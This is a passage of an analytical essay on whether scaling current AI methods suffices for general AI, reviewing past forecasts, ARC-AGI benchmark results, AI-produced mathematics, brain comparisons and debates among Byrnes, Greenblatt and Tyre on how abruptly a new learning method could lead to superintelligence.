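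In 2020 Gwern expected developers to scale up GPT-3 by a factor of 100 to 1,000. GPT-4 came out less than three years later, and outside estimates put its training compute at roughly 70 times GPT-3's. Gwern also projected that a thousandfold increase would cut the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would be able to do, which is what most people care about. Gwern wrongly thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

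Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, made specific predictions in a 2021 story that described AI year by year up to 2026. According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, among his best were that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that no models that year would be substantially bigger than 2023's. One of the worst was that the hype would begin to fade because the high expectations of 2022 and 2023 would not be met.

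Gwern wrote a longer list of forecasts in May 2022 and later added notes on how they had turned out. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern expected the number of parameters in ordinary transformers to stop growing after Google's PaLM, because the Chinchilla results favoured smaller models and more text. This forecast seems to have held for models whose size is known. Gwern also wrote that automated theorem proving "may be near a phase transition", two years before a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The mistake Gwern considers most important was expecting the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly.

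Two of the 2022 forecasts test the sufficiency claim more directly, because they named weaknesses that scale would remove. Gwern expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by images subtly altered to deceive them, but later marked this forecast "not yet proven". The other forecast was that lifelong learning would be "something that just happens naturally when training online". Gwern still thinks research supports this, but notes that companies don't use it in practice. Sutton and Javed consider lifelong learning the main thing today's methods lack, which makes this the most relevant of these forecasts, and it remains open after more than four years.

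Early in 2025, there was a reasonable case that scaling up reasoning training would cause a jump in AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says this might have raised METR's time horizon to eight hours by that August. Instead, the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. A fairly new method with far more compute had sped up progress but had not caused a very large jump.

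### What sceptics ruled out

Nost's forecast of July 2021 is probably the most carefully argued sceptical one. Nost expected larger language models to automate routine language tasks, which they do, and to get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning. Nost thought they would still be weak at reasoning compared with their other abilities, "and little will come of it". The big gains depended on reasoning training, so a strict reader could call the forecast untested. But nost said only that future models might be "sub-systems in an AGI one day", so the essay would not have prepared a reader for the models of 2026. By November 2021 nost no longer endorsed all of the essay.

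In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In March 2024 he made a more testable forecast for the year: "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, but it did release o1 and announce o3, so one critic judged the forecast plainly false. Another reader thought Marcus would have been clearly right if he had predicted that no model released in 2024 would, through larger-scale pretraining, improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

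Marcus has since made a better test. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-level discovery. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts reports that OpenAI's model is "a genuine advance" but knows of no AI that has yet done any of the ten. Another task is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check, and the computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that AI is close to doing this.

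Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder forecast in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If somebody pushes a table, an object resting on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and that a model trained only on text would never learn it, even if it were "GPT-5000". Fourteen months later, GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind. Text apparently contains more indirect evidence about the physical world than LeCun thought, as Gwern had argued.

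In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason why such models were doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, then:

probability that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, the formula predicts that an answer of 1,000 tokens will be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens and get hard problems right more often as a result. The formula treats every error as permanent, but a model can notice a mistake and correct it. LeCun could reply that reasoning training is the kind of change he wanted, but it is a much smaller change than the new architectures he has recommended, and the models still produce one token after another.

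### Puzzles meant to resist scaling

François Chollet, then at Google, designed a test to distinguish learning quickly from knowing a lot. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his analogy that skill is like driving on existing roads and intelligence is like building new ones. His 2019 test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The rules use only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so memorised answers are little help.

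People find the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that now runs the tests, two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Over those four years, the loss of language models kept falling and they improved greatly at most other tasks. Chollet's prediction that larger models would not be enough was correct for that period.

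In December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI, or 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much compute on each puzzle. ARC Prize introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, and each was solved by at least two members of the public. By September 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-2 were already above 90%. That month GPT-6 Astra solved much of ARC-AGI-3, which had been out for less than six months. Most of the later figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

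| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7–87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Best frontier model | under 1% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
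| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

Models took about five years to pass the first version and about fifteen months to pass the second. This counts against the view that either version required a decisive insight, since no known discovery separates the models that failed from those that passed a year later.

GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the preview version of o3 scored more than 75%. The two models had roughly equal pretraining losses, so the improvement must have come mainly from reasoning training and from the compute o3 used on each puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the preview on most of the public practice puzzles. GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining but no reasoning training, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has less than a sixth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in August 2026.

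Chollet explains o3's success by comparing a language model to a store of small programs. An ordinary model runs the stored program that best matches the prompt, so it fails if the puzzle needs a program that isn't there. A reasoning model can try combinations of stored programs until it has built a new one. The Decoder reports that he credits the progress to this change, which he calls test-time adaptation and dates to 2024.

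Much smaller systems have also done surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won an ARC Prize award, has only about 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another prize-winning system used no pretraining at all and still solved 20% to 34% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. So a clever method can replace a great deal of compute on puzzles like these. But the specialised systems did not stay ahead. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle, while Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. Within a year, general-purpose models had passed 90%. This fits the pattern Sutton described, although the general method that won was not pretraining alone.

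### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple games. The player gets no rules and no goal, and has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the AI completes a level, its score is:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

The test squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* quotes a critic who thought the foundation had designed this method to produce low scores. Squaring does make a rise from poor to good look more abrupt, as all-or-nothing scoring did for GPT-3's arithmetic.

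The change of setup explains only part of the jump in September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that setup, and 99.9% on one that the foundation had adapted to OpenAI's software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8%.

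On the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Across all levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup and at least 96.7% on the adapted one. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in retaining information from earlier moves. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rules out software made for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* indicates that the older Sol model had also been at a disadvantage on the standard setup, so the improvement between the two models may have been smaller than it appears in the table.

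In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, even once AI could finish the games. About 500 members of the public had played the games to set the human standard. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

This result also weakens the common objection that deep learning needs far too many examples. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which first had to learn from 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did. That count excludes what Astra learned in training, and likewise what the people had learned since birth.

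Astra wrote itself compact notes in a sort of algebra, recording where objects were and which actions to take in what order. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, finds this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". The notes suggest that symbols are useful for such problems. But Marcus acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the system works, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that its engineers built in a separate symbolic module. If the model learned to write such notes through training, that fits Gwern's account at least as well as Marcus's.

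ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", but this is weak evidence for the missing-insight view. OpenAI has attributed the model to years of research and big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without naming a discovery. The step was also much less visible elsewhere. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) notes that Astra scored 61 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol and below Claude Fable 5.1's 66. A decisive insight should have raised nearly all scores at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November, so within about two months a rival had matched whatever OpenAI had found.

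Chollet has changed his forecast more than his theory. In a 2024 interview he said that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years, because enthusiasm for language models drew people away from other ideas. TechRadar still quoted the remark in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". By September 2026, according to Pixel Magazine, he was saying that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he had moved his date for AGI earlier. His claim about pretraining was right about GPT-4.5 but may not be right about Astra, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 and nobody outside the company knows how much that contributed to Astra.

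Neither he nor his colleagues call the new models AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

### New mathematics

In 2023 Patel asked why language models had not made a single discovery by connecting two facts, when they had memorised so much of what people know. Sceptics took this as a sign that the models could only recombine what they had read. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this claim, because the training data does not contain their proofs.

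In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply n-digit integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, which most experts had believed impossible. The same work covered the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering. In November OpenAI proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, the minimum number of operations for a transform of n inputs is about n times the square root of log n. For a million inputs, with logarithms to base 2, the square root lowers the multiplier of n from about 20 to about 4.5.

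Later in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an old question about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI that month.

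These results refute the claim that such systems cannot discover anything. The multiplication algorithm is especially hard to explain as recombination, since the literature would have led a reader in the opposite direction. The systems built on human work, and the five experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited that work, but mathematicians build on earlier work too.

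A better reply for believers in a missing insight is that computers can check proofs, so a system could succeed in mathematics and still be seriously weak at work that nobody can check quickly. On the other hand, systems that discover new algorithms could also look for better learning algorithms. If general AI does need another idea, a language model might find it, perhaps sooner than the record of human researchers suggests.

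### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the index evidently doesn't measure something that matters to an employer.

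On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble telling which findings were important. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, a more clearly defined task.

A model that can't recognise better work than its own will have trouble improving without a checker. That inability might be the missing piece that nost and others suspected, or it might just reflect companies' focus on mathematics and code in reasoning training. The results also come from one small organisation with an unusual line of work. But an average of 82% is hard to reconcile with the purest version of the missing-insight view, on which an incomplete system is of little use. It would fit the version in which scaling achieves a lot and then stalls, if scores on such tasks now stop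 rising. Supporters of that version could state today the level at which they expect scores to stall.

### What researchers believe

Most AI researchers have doubted the sufficiency claim. In a survey of 475 people for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey measures opinion, and experts' opinions about AI progress have a mixed record, as Steinhardt's own forecast showed. The question was also vague, because respondents could have counted reasoning models, which had only just appeared, as a current approach or as something new.

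Sutskever's doubts carry some weight because he did as much as anyone to make scaling happen, though he now runs a company that depends on finding new ideas. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he announced a new age of research and said he didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform what models could do. He also thought they generalise dramatically worse than people. A few days later he added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important will continue to be missing".

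Sutskever's forecast is one of the few clear statements of the overtaking version made in advance. Its first half has held for a year, because progress sped up. For the second half, he named no test that would show the missing thing had arrived. The closest measure so far of how well a model generalises is whether it can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person. The result on that test counted against his forecast, while the results on Epoch AI's tasks supported it.

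## Brains, and whether a better method would arrive suddenly

When Sutskever says that models generalise badly, he is comparing them with people. Both sides of the dispute appeal to the human brain, the one system everyone agrees has general intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different abilities, which may mean that a small change in design can make intelligence much more general. Neuroscientists don't know how the brain learns, so it may use a better method than any in AI. If it does, a lot depends on how long developers would need to get from a first impressive version of that method to one that surpasses people.

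### Chimpanzees and humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which left natural selection little time to build anything complicated. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky infers that the difference in design must be fairly small, because selection produced it by adding a limited number of genes. Selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, yet the same brains later built nuclear power stations, which take physics, chemistry and metallurgy that no early human practised. Yudkowsky guesses that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but they haven't got even 10% of the way to the Moon. A small addition to a chimpanzee's design can apparently open up a huge number of fields at once.

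Christiano had already answered this in 2018. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and the traits it favours change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly as a side effect. Similarly, a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late may learn it very fast because of years of related mathematics, so their skill at algebra would jump without a similar jump in their skill at physics. Christiano thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because selection never favoured usefulness, so their example doesn't show that usefulness is hard to reach gradually. Developers do reward usefulness in AI, so he expects it to grow smoothly.

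He also put a limit on how much the human case can prove. Let q be the probability, before looking at apes, that his explanation is right and selection would produce a jump even if intelligence improves smoothly under direct pressure. Then:

largest factor by which the jump can raise the odds that intelligence is inherently jumpy = 1 ÷ q

The odds can at most double if q is one half, but they could rise tenfold if q is one in ten, so the strength of the evidence depends on how plausible his explanation was to begin with.

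Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because Christiano had shown that the human case might not carry over to AI, then assumed smooth progress by default without deriving it from anything known about brains. For Yudkowsky, the main fact is still that somewhere among the possible designs there is a place "where you move a bump and get a lump of capability", and AI researchers could come across it too. But he conceded that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality directly. He also granted that systems such as GPT-3 were already, in a shallow way, more general than an animal at a similar stage.

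The disagreement partly comes down to why apes never developed much culture, meaning skills and knowledge that pass from one animal to another and build up. Culture may become valuable quite abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, then:

average number of generations a skill lasts = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

A skill passed on with 90% accuracy lasts 10 generations, at 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture take off abruptly, even if selection had favoured culture all along, which would support Yudkowsky. Or selection may have neglected culture because its benefits go mostly to the group, as Christiano's view would suggest. Language is useless to the first animal that has it, and a teacher gains little by teaching. One AI researcher gave 40% to the abrupt explanation, 45% to neglect, and 15% to the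 possibility that cultural skills are simply too complex to evolve easily, and called all three figures very rough.

Developers can also neglect useful methods and abilities. Many AI researchers gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Companies can train directly only for what they can measure, which at present favours mathematics and code. An ability that nobody measures could lag for years and then appear quickly as a by-product of something else, as culture may have done in human ancestors. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that customers pay for and can judge quickly.

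### Counting neurons

Both sides can also use the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. People used to say, without much evidence, that the human brain has 100 billion neurons. Her laboratory dissolved brain tissue into a liquid full of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples and multiplied to estimate the total. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) she reports an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men.

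A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons get bigger too. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 11 times as heavy. A rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, which weighs about 1.5 kilograms. The human brain has roughly as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size, so Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. She estimates that a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons, a third as many as a human.

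Believers in scaling can say that evolution got from ape to human by adding more of the same parts, just as OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3. No new organ or special type of neuron seems to account for the difference between apes and humans.

A believer in a missing insight can reply that a threefold increase in size is tiny. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and still could not reverse the letters of a word. If a threefold increase is enough to make a good design general, and language models have grown by far more without becoming general, they probably lack the design. On this view, apes already had it, and perhaps much simpler animals did too. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that rat brains may contain all the fundamental insights, and that later evolution solved problems such as supplying a bigger brain with oxygen. A researcher who found the design could avoid those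 problems and enlarge the system by changing one number in a program and buying more chips.

We can't choose between these readings from neuron counts alone, because the counts leave out how the neurons are connected and what rule they learn by. Neuron counts don't predict ability very well either. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Its cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has fewer than 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. But a pilot whale's cortex has about 37 billion by one count, more than twice as many as a human's.

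Brain growth also doesn't explain the whole gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer. People with modern brains lived for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so knowledge that people accumulated later accounts for much of it. Language models receive a large part of that knowledge in pretraining. If access to culture made the human takeoff so abrupt, AI has already had much of the benefit, and a second jump would have to come from something else.

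### Byrnes's case for a very short final stretch

Byrnes thinks the missing method is the one the brain uses to learn. His 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a future kind of AI will work on the same principles as the brain and owe little to language models. He expects that once this AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence, an AI much better and faster than people in essentially every field, will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

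Byrnes starts with the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that begins life nearly blank. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Dozens of theories explain what the layers do, and they contradict one another. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that sees, talks, does science and founds companies, but the existing simulations are toy models. Byrnes concludes that at least one important learning method is still undiscovered, and that it must be fairly simple because it fits in the genome.

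A natural objection is that somebody would have found such a method by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but lists a few ideas that seem to have arrived later than they could have, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and says that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant answer. The hypothesis has since turned out to be provable. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), mathematicians at Anthropic worked with Claude to publish about 17 million lines of proof code. Code of that length doesn't look elegant, though proofs written for a computer are far longer than proofs written for people.

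Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI could learn from scratch to human level with about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this would be about 2 × 10^22, which a single gaming graphics card could manage. A commenter on the essay gave a higher estimate of roughly 3 × 10^23 operations for the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Training GPT-3 took about that much, which would cost about $200,000 at 2025 prices. On either figure, thousands of groups could afford the experiment. But a brain also starts with whatever evolution built into it, and another commenter asked why the computation behind evolution should not count too.

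These claims make a jump possible, but they are not enough to support the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. Byrnes's main reason for that estimate is that the core is simple. He adds that a brain-like system would not get human knowledge by imitating people, as a language model does. Imitation makes a language model useful early, but the model may stop improving near the limit of what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, and nearly all the difficulty would lie in getting it to the point where anyone took notice. Any obstacle that could stop it from passing the human level would probably have stopped it from reaching that level.

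Byrnes also sees plenty of room above the human level. Developers could give the system more neurons, greater speed and stronger curiosity, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. Christiano would say that developers can use these advantages earlier to make up for a weak design, so progress would be gradual. Byrnes replies that this would require an obstacle that allows impressive results but blocks superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that developers who did get stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would make much more sense once somebody understood the outline.

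He therefore puts the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at no more than two years, and possibly zero if a single training run passes both points. This doesn't require an AI that improves itself. He thinks the new method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says that nobody knows.

The argument depends on the premise that no amount of further training will take language models to superintelligence, which Byrnes states but does not defend in the essay. The existence proof is also open to challenge, because nobody understands the cortex and so nobody can be sure that it uses an unfamiliar method. One critic quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience as well as AI, as saying that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The critic added that several newer designs match the transformer without substantially beating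 it. If the critic is right, the cortex may hold no simple undiscovered method, even if our ignorance of it makes it seem that there must be one.

### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt agrees with Byrnes that there is plenty of room above the human level, and his own view doesn't depend on language models getting there. He expects a slower takeoff, of six months to a few years, because he thinks people would first find poor versions of the new method that did only part of what the brain does, or did all of it inefficiently. A method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He says that much of a modern language model could be explained in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to get there.

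Developers could also combine the poor versions with language models, so the two would not have to compete. Nearly every approach to AI can mix imitation with trial and error. A brain-like system would probably do better early on if its developers adapted it to train on the best human data for 10^26 operations, even though no brain learns that way. The gains would then look like an existing trend speeding up.

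Greenblatt thinks inefficiency could hold progress back. The first working version of a better method might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while beating them at some narrower tasks. Developers would run it on the huge data centres built for language models. He expects somebody to use a big cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

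At the rates estimated for language models, a thousandfold gain would take three years by Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, or about 26 years at the 30% a year that Byrnes credits to the core learning algorithm alone. A new method might offer easier gains at first, so either figure could be far too long. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaGo Zero went from a skilled Go player's level to far beyond any human with 30 to 300 times the compute, which points to a shorter gap.

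Another participant gave a biological reason for expecting weak versions. Evolution can keep a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain must be made of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. If there were twenty, a few might be enough for an early general AI, and finding the rest might take years more. But people need not rediscover them in the order they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece was in place. One of the twenty could also matter more than all the others combined, as the transformer apparently did.

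Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well. But people are now used to language models, so a new method that can only write a passable essay will impress nobody in 2026. To impress people, it has to do something language models can't, and he thinks it will manage this only when it is almost finished.

He is also doubtful about combining the methods. He thinks the cortex itself is what AI researchers have yet to figure out, and that they already know about the brain's other useful features, such as learning from prediction errors. He adds that imitation might even do harm. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module that made her repeat his words whenever the same situation came up would probably hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replied that people do learn by imitation, and that models trained on random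 programs from the internet get better at all kinds of other work. Developers need only find some way to use human data, even if the brain's own method can't use it directly.

Byrnes's point about the rising standard is good because it explains how a method could stay obscure until late without anybody being foolish. But it makes the final stretch shorter partly by measuring it from a later point. Years of work on weak versions might come before that point, and specialists could follow that work even if the public ignored it. He thinks little work would remain afterward mostly because he can't name an obstacle, but unforeseen obstacles are common in engineering. Greenblatt's case is weakest in claiming that developers will find a way to combine two methods, since nobody knows what one of them is.

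### What the first complete system would inherit

The strengths of existing models could instead make the arrival more abrupt. Eli Tyre, who has written about the same dispute, starts from Yudkowsky's guess that zero to two more breakthroughs are needed and points out that needing none is very different from needing one. If none is needed, each generation of models will do a bit more than the last, progressing from the level of an intern to a junior developer and eventually a leading researcher. This might take only months inside one company, but it would be continuous.

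If one ingredient is missing, language models will become superhuman in many areas but never do open-ended scientific work by themselves. Tyre's example of such an ingredient is a way for a model to keep learning after release and reorganise its concepts from experience. Eventually somebody will try the right version of it on a model that already has far more knowledge than any person, can process more text at once and works faster. The result would be as crude for its kind as GPT-2 was for language models, but it might already be the most capable mind on Earth. Tyre thinks the change could then take hours or days.

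So the more scaling succeeds without supplying the missing ingredient, the larger the jump when that ingredient arrives. Suppose, for example, that ability at general work is the product of existing strengths and the missing ingredient, and that a person scores 1 on each.

| | Existing strengths | Missing ingredient, before and after | General work, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little scaling beforehand | 0.2 | 0.02, then 0.5 | 0.004, then 0.1 |
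| A lot of scaling beforehand | 5 | 0.02, then 0.5 | 0.1, then 2.5 |

The insight multiplies general ability by 25 in both rows, but it takes the system from well below human ability to well above it only if a lot of scaling has come first.

The example also shows where the argument could fail. If the first version of the new technique raises the missing ingredient only from 0.02 to 0.04, general ability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which is useful but not alarming. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that no amount of knowledge or speed can make up for the missing ingredient. Where they can, developers will already have used them to work around the problem, so the insight will add less.

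Tyre's argument is hard to combine with Byrnes's. A new technique can inherit a language model's knowledge only if developers can attach it to a language model, which Greenblatt expects and Byrnes doubts. A brain-like system that learned from scratch would have the existing chips, and it could read quickly or use language models as tools, but it would not start with a language model's knowledge. Anyone who argues that a wholly separate method would have that knowledge immediately has to explain how the method would acquire it.

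Greenblatt asked Tyre why the insight would not come in stages, starting with a poor version that slightly improves on existing methods. Reasoning training was arguably the largest known breakthrough of the preceding year and a half, and he considered it very continuous. Companies usually test ideas on small models first, which smooths progress, but they do big training runs only occasionally, which can make it jumpier.

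He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump, in which a big algorithmic breakthrough takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within about a month. With less confidence, he gave about 40% to very powerful AI arriving while a shift in methods less than a year old was making progress substantially faster. If the two cases don't overlap, that leaves about half for steadier routes. Only the first case clearly involves a decisive insight. The second is more like reasoning training, except that models would already be close enough to "very powerful" for an ordinary speed-up to take them past that level.

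### AI systems as discoverers of new methods

Language models might also find the missing method themselves. Byrnes disagrees with this objection. He expects them to help researchers as search engines and software libraries do, not to become independent researchers. He says it doesn't matter much to him if he is wrong, because his concern is what happens after the new method appears.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is already more than an ordinary tool. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable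 analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. On that guess, without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and these could include large-scale reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

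Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The scores also come from well-specified tasks. The pace on those tasks could double with AI that runs experiments and fixes code very well but has no idea what a better learning method would look like.

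OpenAI expects more than that. Pachocki reported in a post on pretraining loss that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on the company's code had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, a company could go from 0.76 to that range in five or six months.

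He has some evidence for the forecast. Huxiu reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has contributed to insights about pretraining. The share of tasks lasting two to four hours that OpenAI's agents complete by themselves rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But "conceivably" is a cautious word, and Pachocki has an interest in how people see his company's research. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Nobody has predicted which abilities would appear at a loss of 0.68 either.

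The avalanche Pachocki describes would consist of many advances close together. That is nearer to Hanson's picture of numerous small insights than to Yudkowsky's picture of one or two large ones, so it would not be a missing insight in the usual sense. The result could still be abrupt. If AI researchers made ten years of gradual discoveries in one year, the world would have no more time to adjust than if one person had made a single decisive discovery. An avalanche would also make the sufficiency claim less clear-cut, because known methods and enough compute would have led to general AI, but through ideas that nobody had when the scaling began.

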